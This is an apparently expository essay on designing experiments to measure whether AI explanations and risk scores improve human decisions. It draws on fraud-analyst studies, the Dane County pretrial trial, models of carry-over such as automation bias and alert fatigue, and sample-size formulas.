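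PDR = [Σ (β + δλ)·v over declined legitimate orders + Σ α·v over approved frauds] / [Σ (1 + λ)·v over all legitimate orders]

The parameters stand for the consequences of each decision:

- λ = 3 is the future business that a customer brings, as a multiple of the current order. Customers had returned 2.3 times on average within a year.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a declined customer does not complete the purchase with another card.
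- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the merchant loses a declined customer for good.
- α = 3 is the cost of an approved fraud, as a multiple of the order. It covers the lost goods, the card company's charges and the encouragement to other fraudsters.

The paper prints α as −3, but the formula needs +3, because a negative value would make approved frauds reduce the regret.

Approving a legitimate $100 order earns $100 now and an expected $300 later. Declining it forfeits 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80, or 0.8 times the order's value. If the order is fraudulent, approving it costs $300, or three times its value, and declining it costs nothing. An analyst who wants to minimise regret should therefore decline an order once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or about 21%.

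Analysts with the same accuracy can have different regret. Suppose two analysts review the same 20 orders of $100, of which 3 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 17 × $400 = $6,800. One analyst approves one fraud and declines two legitimate orders, for a regret of ($300 + $160) / $6,800 = 6.8%. The other approves everything, for a regret of $900 / $6,800 = 13.2%. Both are right on 17 of the 20 orders, or 85%. That is higher than the accuracy of any arm in the 2024 experiment, so a merchant that considered only accuracy would do best to approve the whole review band without using analysts.

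The researchers set the parameters after the experiment, using transaction data and conversations with the analysts. The analysts knew that missed fraud was the worse error, but they could not have been using these exact weights. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore recalculated regret with other values, such as α between 1 and 6 and λ between 0 and 5. No two arms differed significantly under any combination.

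They counted each escalation as a correct decision and added 600 seconds to the decision time, assuming that the senior analyst would reach the right decision but need that extra time.

### Results by arm

The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures. It removes the 600-second penalties from the mean time to approximate how long analysts actually spent on a transaction.

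| Arm | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated | Mean time | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 43.8 s |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38.1 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48.1 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 48.8 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42.1 s |
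| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49.1 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 52.6 s |

The score cut the mean time by 27.9 seconds (p = 0.0001) and more than halved escalations (p = 0.003). The mean time includes a ten-minute penalty for each escalation, which is the time an escalation is assumed to take. Fewer escalations account for about 22 of the seconds saved, and faster work at the screen for only about 6. Both savings are worth money to the merchant, but the total depends heavily on the ten-minute assumption. Recalculating regret with different penalties does not test how much the total depends on this assumption, because the formula for regret does not include the penalty.

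Accuracy rose by almost 6 points with the score (p = 0.03), but regret barely changed. Analysts declined fewer legitimate orders, which is the less costly error, but they caught no more fraud than before.

In the test of H2, no explainer significantly changed regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds per transaction (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter 14 seconds (p = 0.03). Most of this increase remains when the penalty is removed, so analysts probably did spend longer on each transaction with these explanations. LIME added about 6 seconds, which was not significant. The study's preprint also reports that analysts declined significantly fewer transactions with TreeSHAP and LIME than with the score alone.

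The explanations looked better in the analysts' own reports than in their decisions. The analysts were sure of their decision on 24% of transactions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Under H3, such confidence should have reduced escalations, but it did not. The explainers did not differ significantly from one another, so the results did not support H4 either.

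For H5, regret was about the same with placebos as with real explanations. Analysts noticed that something was wrong, since they rated the information in the placebo arms lower than in the data-only arm, even though the placebo arms gave them the same data plus the score. Their low opinion of the explanations did not lead them to escalate more.

### Tests, regressions and power

The researchers compared arms in pairs, using t-tests for regret and time and chi-square tests for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a decision was correct. They again used a significance level of 0.10. At that level, about one in ten comparisons will look significant when there is no real difference, and seven arms with several outcomes each allow dozens of comparisons. Jesus and colleagues had corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, but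 Amarasinghe and colleagues describe no such correction. The slowdowns with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter would still be significant after a correction across the three explainers, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.06. Findings reported at p = 0.08 would not be significant after a correction for even two tests.

To make sure that one unusual analyst had not produced the results, the researchers also fitted regressions of this form:

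time = analyst's usual level + effect of the arm + effect of the order's value + error

In the regressions, the score's effect was −27.9 seconds (p = 0.001), TreeSHAP's was +15.9 (p = 0.02) and TreeInterpreter's was +14.2 (p = 0.03). These are almost the same as the simple differences, which rules out one problem, that a slow analyst happened to do a large share of the work in the slow arms. Amarasinghe and colleagues go too far in saying the regressions confirm that randomising transactions among three analysts does not invalidate the conclusions. The regressions assume that an explanation slows every analyst by the same number of seconds, and they have no term for when in the experiment a decision took place.

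Amarasinghe and colleagues also report power, but they calculated it from the differences they observed, which makes the figures less helpful than they look. They give 90% for the effect of the score on decision time, almost 70% for the effect of explanations, and 50% for two comparisons that involve placebos. Power calculated this way mostly restates the p-value, so a result that only just reaches significance always has an observed power of about 50%. They give no figure for regret because it showed no significant differences, but that is where readers most need one, to know whether the study could have detected an improvement large enough to matter to the merchant.

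### Arms that ran in sequence

Chance decided which transactions went into which arm, but the arms themselves did not run side by side. All three analysts first worked with data alone, then with the score, then with explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Random assignment made the batches of transactions comparable. It could not make the analysts comparable from one batch to the next, because by then they had more practice, or were more tired, or had grown used to the experiment. The difference between two arms is therefore a sum:

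observed difference = effect of the new information + effect of the later date

When everyone goes through the arms in the same order, arm and order are confounded, and no analysis can separate their effects.

If practice made the analysts faster, it accounts for some of the time they appeared to save with the score. It also makes the slowdown with explanations more credible, because that slowdown happened despite practice. Fatigue would have the opposite effects. The share of approved transactions is harder to interpret. It rose from 71.7% with data alone to 80.8% with the score, 83.1% with TreeSHAP and over 85% with both placebos. A gradual drift towards approving would produce these numbers. Each new item on the screen may instead have reassured the analysts a little more, although it is hard to see why the seconds in a timestamp would reassure anyone.

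Analysts took 11 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with random features (p = 0.08) and escalated more often (p = 0.03). Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that order could explain this, because analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the random features. Without the escalation penalty, the times are 48 seconds for TreeSHAP and 49 for random features, so the whole difference in speed comes from escalations. This does not fit their explanation very well, because analysts who had stopped reading explanations should have needed less time at the screen. The analysts may simply have become less inclined to escalate, although random features may also take longer to make sense of, which could have hidden the time saved by skipping some of them.

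*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two studies in which a total of 713 participants gave feedback on an AI model in simulated debugging sessions. The order in which they saw the model's outputs had only small effects on the quality of their feedback and on how far they agreed with the model. This is mildly reassuring, but the studies varied the order of outputs within one kind of task, whereas the fraud analysts moved between screens with different information over a much longer period.

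Jesus and colleagues fixed the sequence so that analysts would build up their understanding of the task step by step, because an analyst who has already studied explanations might apply that knowledge when working with data alone. Even the first stage was not free of this problem. The researchers say fraud analysts normally do this task on a screen that includes the score and an explanation, and all three were experienced users of the system. The data-only arm probably took a familiar tool away from them, which is different from testing people who never had it.

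The researchers could have kept data alone as the first stage and still varied the order of the explainers. Three analysts and three explainers are just enough for a rotation:

| Analyst | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TreeSHAP | TreeInterpreter | LIME |
| 2 | TreeInterpreter | LIME | TreeSHAP |
| 3 | LIME | TreeSHAP | TreeInterpreter |

Each explainer then appears once in each position, so steady practice or fatigue affects all three about equally. The score and the explanations could also have alternated in short blocks, but this would have caused more carry-over from one to the other.

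### Short exposure without feedback

The analysts took part alongside their regular jobs, for a few hours a week. If they shared the work equally, each judged about 167 transactions per arm. At 48 seconds per transaction, each analyst would have spent a little over two hours with TreeSHAP. They might have been slower because they were reading something unfamiliar, and the slowdown might shrink after a month. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the estimate is closer to an immediate effect than to the global effect the merchant would see after a long deployment.

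The lack of feedback makes this worse, because the analysts could not find out whether a particular kind of explanation was worth their attention. More hours without feedback would have helped them read explanations faster, but not necessarily use them better.

### What the null result means

A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with an effect that matters. The 2024 study is fairly informative about accuracy. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 90% confidence interval for TreeSHAP, compared with the score alone, from 4 points worse to 4 points better. A merchant that would use explanations only for a gain of at least 5 points can decide against them on this evidence.

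The study is far less conclusive about fraud caught, because only about 75 of the 500 transactions in each arm were fraudulent. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and 38% with TreeSHAP. The same rough calculation gives an interval for TreeSHAP's effect from 24 points worse to 2 points better than the score. The merchant cannot conclude from this that TreeSHAP leaves fraud detection unchanged, and if anything should worry that explanations make analysts miss fraud. Regret is also uncertain, because a few expensive frauds can change it a lot. It was 11.6% with LIME, almost a third higher than with the score alone, but the study could not distinguish this difference from chance.

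To show that explanations make no practical difference, researchers have to name the smallest difference that would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes it. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not do this. They correctly state that they found no evidence of usefulness, but the results for regret don't support their stronger claim that popular explainers are ineffective in this setting.

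These explanations nevertheless probably had little to offer. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, in which case a list of its six main features tells an experienced analyst little that is new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reaches a similar conclusion about an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of texts. The explanations contained hardly any information that people lacked, so it was unsurprising that their judgements barely improved. Explanations may also be less helpful in the review band, because it consists of the transactions about which the model is least certain, and the reasons for a middling score are seldom clear-cut.

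In interviews, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, rather than just see a list of them. They also wanted the interface to use the explanation to direct them to the relevant data. A null result for six coloured lines is not evidence for or against either idea.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both experiments randomised transactions, used the same analysts and kept the main stages in the same order, so none of these choices can explain why their results differ. The experiments differed in the fraud rate, the option to escalate, the transactions used, the number of transactions per arm and the questions asked after each decision. The analysts also had experience from the first experiment when they began the second.

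The effect of the fraud rate can be estimated with simple arithmetic. If analysts in the 2021 study had caught the same share of frauds and approved the same share of legitimate orders in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been

0.15 × (fraud caught) + 0.85 × (legitimate orders approved)

| Arm | 2021, as published | 2021, recalculated for 15% fraud | 2024, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
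| Data alone | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

The recalculated accuracy with data alone almost equals the 2024 result, so the difference in fraud rate is enough to explain why accuracy was so much lower in 2021. The recalculation also undermines a main finding of the 2021 study, that analysts decide most accurately with data alone. At the real fraud rate, they would have been more accurate with any of the three explainers. The recalculation assumes that analysts behave the same way whatever the fraud rate. Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt this, because people who expect little fraud may judge poorly when half of the transactions they see are fraudulent.

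The fraud rate does not explain why the score's effect differed between 2021 and 2024. The recalculated effect for 2021 is still −5 points, against almost +6 in 2024. With only 200 transactions per arm, the 2021 figure has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so chance may explain much of the difference. The explainers' ranking by speed also changed. Analysts were slowest with LIME in 2021, significantly slower than with TreeInterpreter, but fastest with LIME in 2024.

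The two studies disagree less about the explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues claim. Neither found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. The 2024 paper presents the contrast as proof that seemingly trivial design choices can reverse a conclusion. The recalculation supports this for the fraud rate, but the researchers made the other changes all at once, so nobody can tell which of those mattered.

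### All the analysts available

Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal experiment would have enough people to randomise users as well as transactions, but they argue that randomising transactions was enough to test their hypotheses about usefulness. They add that the three participants were all the analysts available in the setting where the merchant would use the explanations.

The second argument works if the merchant only wants to know whether to show explanations to these three people, because they are then the whole population and not a sample. Studying more analysts from elsewhere would answer a different question. The argument no longer works if the merchant hires a fourth analyst, or if a reader takes the study as evidence about explanations for fraud analysts in general. It also doesn't address the confounding of arm with order, which would be just as serious with three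 hundred analysts who all went through the arms in the same order.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that among the few papers that test explanations on people, a number used only two or three domain experts, so three is not unusually low for this field. Some of these tests consisted of asking participants whether they found something explainable. By comparison, a test with 3,500 decisions on real transactions, a score-only control and two placebos is demanding.

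Neither fraud experiment appears to have been replicated in published work. The closest later evidence comes from a bank's system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that analysts there found charts of SHAP values time-consuming and hard to interpret without knowing how the model defined its features, which is consistent with the slowdown in the fraud study. The developers then added short summaries written by a language model, and analysts reported that they could form a first impression of an alert sooner. Nobody randomised the summaries or reported measured decision times. Both would be useful checks on the analysts' reports, because the fraud analysts had high confidence in explanations that did not help them.

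## When one decision affects the next

In a transaction-level study, the transactions without an explanation serve as the control. This works only if analysts decide them as they would if they had never seen an explanation. Suppose Ana, one of the merchant's analysts, has learned from explanations to look for mismatched addresses. If she spots a mismatch on a fraudulent order that has no explanation, and declines it when she would otherwise have approved it, the researcher counts this correct decision in the control arm.

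The explanations improved Ana's decisions in both arms, so the difference between the arms understates the benefit. This is contamination of the control cases.

The explained transactions can mislead as well. If Ana gets explanations on only half of her transactions, she has less practice in using them than she would have after a full rollout, and she may never use them as well. Let A stand for accuracy on explained transactions and U for accuracy on unexplained ones, with the analyst's history in parentheses. The amount by which a transaction-level study falls short of the global effect is then

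global effect − estimate = [A(always) − A(mixed)] + [U(mixed) − U(never)]

The first bracket is the missing practice and the second is the contamination. In the earlier invented example, analysts who always had explanations got 83% right and analysts who never had them got 80%. When a coin flip decided whether to show an explanation for each transaction, analysts got 80.5% right in both arms, so the study missed the whole global effect of 3 points. Missing practice accounted for 83 − 80.5 = 2.5 of those points, and contamination for 80.5 − 80 = 0.5.

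Contamination can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose analysts get 80% of transactions right with explanations, whatever their history, and 80% right if they have never had any, so the explanations don't improve accuracy. If analysts come to depend on the explanations and get only 76% right when they are missing, the study will report a benefit of 4 points, but only because dependence lowered accuracy on the control transactions.

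### Three ways a judge's response can change

Raji and Liu, who questioned the no-interference assumption for the judge in Dane County, also worked out what happens when it fails. In Raji and Liu's model, a judge without a risk score makes his or her own default decision. With a score, the judge switches to the recommended decision with probability J whenever the two differ. They call J the judge's responsiveness. Earlier researchers mostly treated it as a fixed trait of the judge, but Raji and Liu let it depend on the cases the judge has already seen. In the simplest versions, b is the judge's initial responsiveness and a is the strength of the carry-over:

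- **Exposure:** J = b + a × (share of cases so far that came with a score). A judge who rarely sees a score may stick to a routine that ignores it.
- **Limited capacity:** J = b − a × (share of cases so far that came with a high-risk score). A judge can react to only so many warnings.
- **Lost trust:** J = b − a × (share of cases so far that came with a score that proved wrong).

Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the share of arrestees who face cash bail by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that b is 0.5, a is 0.4, half of all scores are high-risk, and a quarter are wrong. The table compares the effect on bail decisions in a study that shows half of the scores with the effect if the court showed all of them.

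| Model | J, half of cases scored | Effect in the study | J, all cases scored | Effect of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.70 | 14 points | 0.90 | 18 points |
| Limited capacity | 0.40 | 8 points | 0.30 | 6 points |
| Lost trust | 0.45 | 9 points | 0.40 | 8 points |

Raji and Liu prove the general result for two identical judges. They compare two schemes. In the case-level scheme, both judges see scores on half of their cases. In the other, one judge sees every score and the other sees none. If ρ is the effect of following every recommendation (20 points here), the case-level estimate is too low by aρ/2 under the exposure model. Under the other two models it is too high, by aρ/2 times the share of high-risk scores in one and aρ/2 times the share of wrong scores in the other.

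The error can be much larger if responsiveness changes abruptly. In another version of the exposure model, the judge ignores all scores until the share of scored cases passes a threshold, and follows every score from then on. With a threshold of 60%, a study that scores half of the cases would find almost no effect after the first few cases, even though scoring every case would have an effect of 20 points.

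In these models, the judge's decisions without a score never change, so the control cases are uncontaminated and all the error comes from the scored cases. Ruling out contamination therefore does not rule out carry-over.

It is less certain how well the models describe real judges. Raji and Liu took the mechanisms from research in psychology, economics and human–computer interaction, and they acknowledge that the evidence on limited capacity is mixed, since some researchers have found that people under pressure rely on algorithms more. The lost-trust model also requires people to learn about the algorithm's mistakes before they decide later cases. That assumption does not fit pretrial detention well, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. It fits medical diagnosis better, because the patient's condition often becomes clear whatever the doctor decided.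 The analysts in the fraud experiments got no feedback on outcomes, so they could not have lost trust in this way, although they could have lost it by reading explanations that looked absurd.

### How carry-over biases estimates of accuracy

A harsher bail decision isn't necessarily a better one. Wang and Baiocchi took up the idea of modelling carry-over but looked at whether decisions are correct. Wang and Baiocchi consider a choice between two options, such as approve or decline, and three patterns in how people's agreement with an algorithm changes:

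- **Growing automation bias:** People agree with the algorithm more and more, whether or not it is right.
- **Alert fatigue:** People agree less each time they see the algorithm make a mistake.
- **Calibrated reliance:** People learn to agree more when the algorithm is right and less when it is wrong.

Each person has an exposure level S between 0 and 1, a running average of past assistance in which recent cases count most:

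Sₜ = r·Sₜ₋₁ + (1 − r)·Zₜ₋₁

Z is 1 if a case came with assistance and 0 if it did not, and r sets how slowly old experience fades. S climbs towards 1 if every case comes with assistance, and settles around 0.5 in a study where half of them do. For alert fatigue, only assisted cases on which the algorithm was wrong add to S.

Suppose an algorithm is correct 80% of the time, and people on their own would choose its recommendation in 60% of cases. Assistance has an initial pull of 0.1, so agreement rises by 10 percentage points the first time people receive it. The carry-over is 0.2, so agreement changes by up to 20 more percentage points as S goes from 0 to 1.

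Under growing automation bias, agreement reaches 60 + 10 + 20 = 90% with constant assistance but only 60 + 10 + 10 = 80% on the assisted cases in the study. Switching to the algorithm's answer corrects a mistake 80% of the time and creates one 20% of the time, an average gain of 0.6 correct decisions per switch. The true long-run effect on accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18 percentage points, while the study's estimate is 0.6 × 20 = 12. Automation bias improves decisions here because the algorithm is right more often than not.

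Under calibrated reliance, the change in agreement depends on whether the algorithm is right on the case at hand. With constant assistance, agreement rises from 60% to 90% when the algorithm is right and falls to 50% when it is wrong. The gain in accuracy is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. In the study, agreement rises to 80% when the algorithm is right and stays at 60% when it is wrong, because the ten-point effect of practice cancels the initial pull toward the algorithm. The estimated gain is therefore 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

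Wang and Baiocchi derive general formulas for the bias (the estimate minus the true effect). In the long-run versions, p is the share of cases with assistance, μ is the algorithm's accuracy and β is the carry-over, which is negative for alert fatigue. The last three columns use p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and |β| = 0.2.

| Pattern | Long-run bias | True effect | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
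| Calibrated reliance | −(1 − p)β | 0.26 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Alert fatigue | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | 0.036 | 0.048 | +0.012 |

The factor 1 − p is the share of cases that people handle without assistance, which gives them less experience with it than they would get in a full rollout. If that experience makes assistance more useful, people in the study benefit less from assistance and the estimate is too low. In this example, the underestimate is largest for calibrated reliance because practice teaches people to accept good advice and reject bad advice, which helps them on every case. Practice that only makes people agree more often helps them when the algorithm is right but hurts them when it is wrong.

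Alert fatigue reverses the direction of the error because here experience makes assistance less useful. People who receive advice on half of their cases see half as many of the algorithm's mistakes, so they keep more of their trust in it. Their agreement falls from the initial 70% to 66% with constant assistance, but only to 68% in the study. The study therefore overstates the benefit by a third.

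Stronger fatigue could make a harmful tool look useful. With a carry-over of −0.6, agreement would fall to 58% under constant assistance, below the 60% agreement among people who never saw the advice, and accuracy would drop by 1.2 points. In the study, agreement would be 64% and accuracy would appear to rise by 2.4 points. For an algorithm that is better than chance, the bias from fatigue is greatest when its accuracy is 75%. The bias is smaller for a more accurate algorithm because it makes fewer of the mistakes that cause fatigue, and smaller for a less accurate one because agreeing with it has less effect on people's accuracy.

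### Why a longer study does not help

More decisions per person reduce random error but also give carry-over more time to develop, so they do not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. The next table applies Wang and Baiocchi's formulas to the automation-bias example with r = 0.9, which makes exposure depend mostly on the last ten or twenty cases.

| Decisions per person | Estimate | True effect, average over the study | True effect at the last decision |
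|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 points | 10.2 points | 13.4 points |
| 50 | 10.8 points | 15.6 points | 17.9 points |
| 500 | 11.9 points | 17.8 points | 18.0 points |

The gap between the estimate and the average true effect grows from about 2 points to about 6. A merchant planning a permanent rollout is more interested in the effect in the last column. The estimate falls short of it even in a short study, partly because the estimate averages in decisions that people made before they had much practice.

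The bias also arises under other assumptions about the shape of the carry-over. Wang and Baiocchi prove that a study that randomises decisions gives a biased estimate of the global effect if each person makes at least two decisions and their outcomes steadily improve, or steadily worsen, with the number of assisted cases so far.

The three patterns leave out contamination because they assume a skilling effect of zero to keep the mathematics simple. Contamination can make the estimate considerably worse. In the calibrated-reliance example, practice accounts for 10 of the 16 points that the study finds. If the advice also taught people enough to improve their unassisted decisions by 10 points, the study would find only 6 points, although the effect compared with people who never had the tool would still be 26.

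When few people take part, a biased estimate may still be more accurate than an unbiased one. Wang and Baiocchi simulated the total error, which combines bias and random variation, and compared randomising decisions with a design that staggers when people start and stop receiving assistance. The staggered design is unbiased but noisier. Under growing automation bias, it had the smaller total error only with at least about 175 people when the carry-over was 0.2, and about 3,700 when it was 0.05. A study with three fraud analysts has far fewer than either number, so carry-over is a reason to interpret its transaction-level estimate cautiously, but hardly a reason to randomise analysts instead.

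### The Dane County trial

The court experiment in Dane County shows how hard it is to tell whether carry-over occurred. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed its first 12 months. The experiment tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates from 1 to 6 an arrestee's risk of missing a court date and, separately, of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the supporting information.

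The data cover 1,891 cases and one judge. When not shown a score, the judge released 705 of 943 arrestees (74.8%) on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment. When shown a score, the judge released 705 of 948 (74.4%) this way, so showing the score made almost no overall difference to this decision.

Imai and colleagues assumed that a score in one case did not influence decisions in others. They considered this reasonable because they analysed only each person's first arrest. That removes links between cases of the same arrestee, but the same judge still decided all 1,891 cases. They therefore also tested for spillover, meaning carry-over from one case to another.

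The judge decided the cases on 274 different dates, and the data do not record the order of cases within a date. For each case, the researchers calculated the share of cases on the previous hearing date that came with a score. If there was no carry-over from one hearing date to the next, that share should not have predicted the judge's decision once they accounted for whether the current case had a score. The test worked as follows:

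1. Number the hearing dates and keep the decisions and scores on even-numbered dates as they were.
2. On odd-numbered dates, replace the record of which cases had a score with fresh coin flips.
3. Measure how strongly the invented shares predict the decisions on the even-numbered dates that follow.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the invented shares predict the decisions at least as well as the real ones.

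The randomly invented shares predicted the judge's decisions at least as well as the real ones 71% of the time (p = 0.71), so Imai and colleagues found no significant evidence of spillover.

Their simulations also showed that the test was likely to detect only a large spillover. It had about 80% power if the odds of a harsher decision were 2.72 times as high when every case on the previous date had a score as when none did. About a quarter of arrestees faced cash bail, so this would mean a rise from 25% to about 48%. The test could easily have missed a spillover half that size. There were about seven cases per hearing date, and with coin flips the share with a score is seldom close to 0 or 1, so the test relied on fairly small differences in exposure. Imai and colleagues themselves advise caution in interpreting the result.

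Raji and Liu raise a more basic objection, which would apply even with far more cases. In their models, responsiveness depends on the judge's average exposure since the start of the study. After a few hundred cases, that average settles near one half and barely moves, even when the scores are reshuffled. Suppose the judge decided in the first month that a score available for only half of the cases was not worth using. The judge would then respond to scores in the same way on every later hearing date, and the test would find nothing.

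I think this limits what the data can reveal, and it also affects the main result. The nearly identical shares of signature bonds are consistent with a score that tells the judge nothing new, but also with a judge who would have used the score if every case had come with one.

 

Raji and Liu used the trial's data to simulate what other designs might have found. They distributed the cases among two or three imaginary judges, took the real judge's decisions as each one's default, and replaced a default with the official recommendation whenever one of their models made the imaginary judge follow it. They report changes relative to the effect in the original trial:

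- **Exposure:** The estimated effects were largest when one of two judges had all the scored cases and the other had none. The distribution of scored cases changed the estimated effect on bail decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men.
- **Limited capacity:** The estimated effect changed with the score at which the algorithm began to recommend detention. The main text and the appendix disagree on whether a lower cut-off reduced the effect or increased it.
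- **Lost trust:** The original recommendations matched later outcomes in about 54% of cases. When the researchers replaced some wrong recommendations with correct ones, the judges followed more of them and the estimated effect grew.

The effect on whether decisions were correct typically changed about a tenth as much as the effect on the decisions themselves.

The researchers programmed the behaviour into the models, so these numbers are not evidence that judges behave this way. The factor of ten also comes from a small group, since only 154 of the 1,891 cases involved non-white women. The default decisions are partly wrong too, because in half of the cases the real judge had already seen the score, and nobody knows what the judge would have decided without it. Raji and Liu say they meant the simulation as an illustration and not as a basis for statistical conclusions.

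### When carry-over is likely to be small

No general estimate of carry-over exists, but the mechanisms suggest where it is likely to be small. An explanation that points to a fact about one order, such as a card reported stolen that morning, teaches an analyst less about the next order than one that reveals a recurring pattern. Alert fatigue, as Wang and Baiocchi model it, can develop only if people find out quickly when the algorithm was wrong. Their other two patterns can occur without this feedback, because the carry-over in them depends only on how often people have had assistance.

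Long experience with a tool also helps, because users' habits have had time to settle. But in the control arm, users then have to work without a familiar tool, as in the fraud experiments.

Assisting more cases reduces the practice with assistance that users miss. With 90% of cases assisted, the bias in the automation-bias example shrinks from 6 points to 1.2. But only 10% of cases are then controls, so the study needs about 2.8 times as many decisions for the same precision. Contamination of the controls may also increase, because users have assistance on almost every case.

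### Checks a designer can run

The simplest precaution is to record the exact order and time of every decision, which the Dane County data did not do for decisions on the same hearing date. The merchant can then compare the difference between the arms early and late in the study. In the automation-bias example, it would grow from 6 points to 12, which is a clear warning that earlier decisions are affecting later ones. A constant difference does not rule out such effects, because explanations that improve decisions equally in both arms leave it unchanged.

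It therefore helps to measure the two kinds of carry-over separately, with a regression such as

accuracy = usual level + e × (explanation now) + c × (recent share) + d × (explanation now × recent share)

where the recent share is the proportion of, say, the last ten transactions that came with an explanation. Chance decided which transactions those were, so the comparison is a fair one. If c differs from zero, earlier explanations affect the unexplained transactions, which is contamination. If d differs from zero, they change how much an explanation helps now.

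With a coin flip for every transaction, the recent share mostly stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the regression will detect only large effects. The merchant can widen the range by showing explanations on 20% of transactions in randomly chosen weeks and 80% in the others. This roughly doubles the spread of the recent share. It also makes long-run exposure vary somewhat, which addresses part of Raji and Liu's objection to the Dane County test. Before the study starts, the merchant should use simulation to estimate the smallest carry-over the check could detect. Afterwards it should report a confidence interval, because a high p-value alone is weak evidence that there was no carry-over.

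Another check compares people's decisions on the control cases with what the algorithm would have advised. Wang and Baiocchi point out that researchers can run the algorithm on these cases and store its recommendations without showing them to anyone. If people's unassisted decisions match the hidden recommendations more and more often, they may have learned to imitate the algorithm, or they may have become better at the task. Only a comparison with people who never had assistance can distinguish these explanations.

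### When participants choose the cases

If participants choose which cases enter a study, their past experience with a tool can distort the study before randomisation. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in an experiment with software developers, who proposed tasks from their own work. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. Another was torn about joining a follow-up study because they liked using AI so much. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably "a bad proxy" for the real effect on these developers' productivity.

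Randomisation does not correct for participants choosing which tasks to put forward, because it makes the two arms comparable only for those tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for 50 of them and save nothing on the rest. The average saving across all 100 is 25%. If the developer holds back 40 of the 50 tasks on which AI helps, the remaining 60 are randomised and the average saving among them is about 8%. A larger sample chosen in the same way would estimate the 8% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 25%.

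Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks once people know their arm, but those who dislike working without AI could still refuse to take part or drop out. The merchant's risk is that analysts might pick orders from a queue, or skip an order after seeing whether it has an explanation. The merchant should fix the list of transactions before randomising, assign them to analysts automatically, and keep every assigned transaction in the analysis even if the analyst passes it on. The Dane County trial avoided this problem because only the clerk knew which case number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case towards an even or an odd number.

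## How many experts a user-level study needs

Assigning each analyst to one arm for the whole study keeps explanations from affecting the control decisions, but it also means the sample consists of analysts rather than decisions. An analyst tends to be similarly careful or hasty across transactions, so 500 decisions by three analysts in one arm provide far less information than 500 decisions by 500 different people. How much less depends on how much analysts differ from one another.

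### From decisions to people

Suppose for a moment that every decision came from a different person. The merchant could then use a standard formula, which *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* also uses, for the number of decisions each arm needs:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the study should be able to detect and σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If analysts decide about 80% of transactions correctly, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and 500 decisions per arm are enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many decisions per arm.

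The next ingredient is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in outcomes that is due to differences between people. If k people in an arm each make m decisions, the variance of the arm's average is

ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km)

The left-hand term comes from differences between people and the right-hand term from variation among each person's own decisions. The average of n independent decisions would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the number of people each arm needs:

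k = n[(1 − ρ)/m + ρ]

Health researchers use the same result when they randomise clinics or schools. They usually write it as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and multiply the sample size by it. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* credits this simple version to Donner, Birkett and Buck.

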